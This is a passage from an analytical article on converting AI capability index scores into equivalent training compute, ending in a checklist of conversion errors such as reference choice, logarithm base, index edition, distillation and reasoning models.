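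Astra is no longer the newest case. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* marks the model as deprecated and suggests GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and *The Epoch Brief* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the index. If GPT-5 is still at 150 in that edition, Fable 5.2 is 24 points ahead, or about 400× the training compute on the mean slope, 150× on LLaMA 2 and 4,400× on LLaMA 3.1. Seven more points multiply the LLaMA 2 figure by about 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 figure by about 12.

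### A checklist for published conversions

Most conversion errors leave some trace in the numbers, so a reader can often spot them without access to the data. These are the details an author should supply, and what tends to go wrong when one is missing.

- The reference, by name. An author who leaves it out could report the same 17 points as anything from 8× to 380×. If the scores are there, a reader can work out the slope as ΔC/ln R. A claim of 100× for 17 points implies a slope of 3.7 index points, between LLaMA 3.1 and the mean of the Meta families. An implied slope of around 8 suggests a frontier line, on which efficiency growth is close to zero by construction.

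- The slope, with its interval and the base of its logarithm. Ho and colleagues write "log" for the natural logarithm. Someone who reads their equation in base ten turns 36× on LLaMA 2 into 3,700×. A slope per factor of ten, like the one Mertens and colleagues report, is 2.3 times as large as the same slope per factor of e, so mixing the two in the restatement rule gives an exponent that is off by 2.3. If the interval is missing, large results look as firm as small ones. A slope that is 20% too high or too low moves a true ratio of 2 only to 1.8 or 2.4, but it moves a ratio of 1,000 to about 320 or 5,600.

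- The range of compute that the reference models cover. With a narrow range, the result will jump when the author drops a single model. If the range is wide enough but ends far below the score, the thing to look at is the equivalent compute itself, divided by the compute of the largest reference model. A quotient in the thousands means that the result is mostly extrapolation, and probably too low.

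- The edition of the index, for the slope as well as for the scores. When an author mixes editions, the usual symptom is that two analyses of the same two models on the same named family disagree. Not every score called ECI is from Epoch AI, either. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page on the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

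- The mix of benchmarks, at least roughly. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first kind, which was not statistically significant. If only the later of two models had such an advantage, its equivalent compute would double on the mean slope. An advantage that both models share would drop out of the ratio.

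- Whether distilled models are included, in the reference and among the models it converts. Distilled models at the small end of a reference family raise every ratio, the larger ones most. Distillation among the converted models affects only the models that had it. In a series over time, this tends to appear as a jump in the multiplier at one model and a drop at the next one trained without a teacher. Running the analysis with and without distilled models is cheap and shows how much depends on them.

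- Whether reasoning models are included, and at what setting. In the table up to December 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 140.4 and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, scores 145.1. The conversion credits the second with 3.2 times the equivalent compute on the mean slope, although the two presumably share most of their pre-training. A sudden step in the multiplier at a developer's first reasoning model is a sign of this.

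The reasoning problem also affects how comparable two gaps are. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text before any post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi sees little difference in these figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a very large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. If that reading is right, the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, whereas better pre-training probably contributed to the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra. Converting the scores into training compute doesn't separate these sources of improvement. The perplexity evidence is not that firm, because OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of held-out text, the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens, and the researcher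 Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

A newer model may also be tested with less time per task than the older one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Minutes don't measure FLOP, but a comparison at equal time would presumably show a larger gap between the two models, and so a larger ratio of equivalent compute.

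The last thing to look for is a second reference, which shows how much of the result depends on the slope and allows a consistency check. If both references are straight lines, ln R on one divided by ln R on the other is the same for every pair of models. For LLaMA 3.1 and LLaMA 2 the quotient is 1.67, whether the pair is GPT-4 and GPT-5 or GPT-5 and Astra. If two published results break this pattern by more than rounding can explain, one of the lines is curved, the author changed editions between the two calculations, or the arithmetic is wrong. For claims about efficiency, the second reference should have a clearly different slope. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 are so close that they will nearly always give the same answer on whether efficiency rose, whereas LLaMA 2 and the frontier line give opposite answers for Astra for any increase in training compute between 8-fold and 36-fold.
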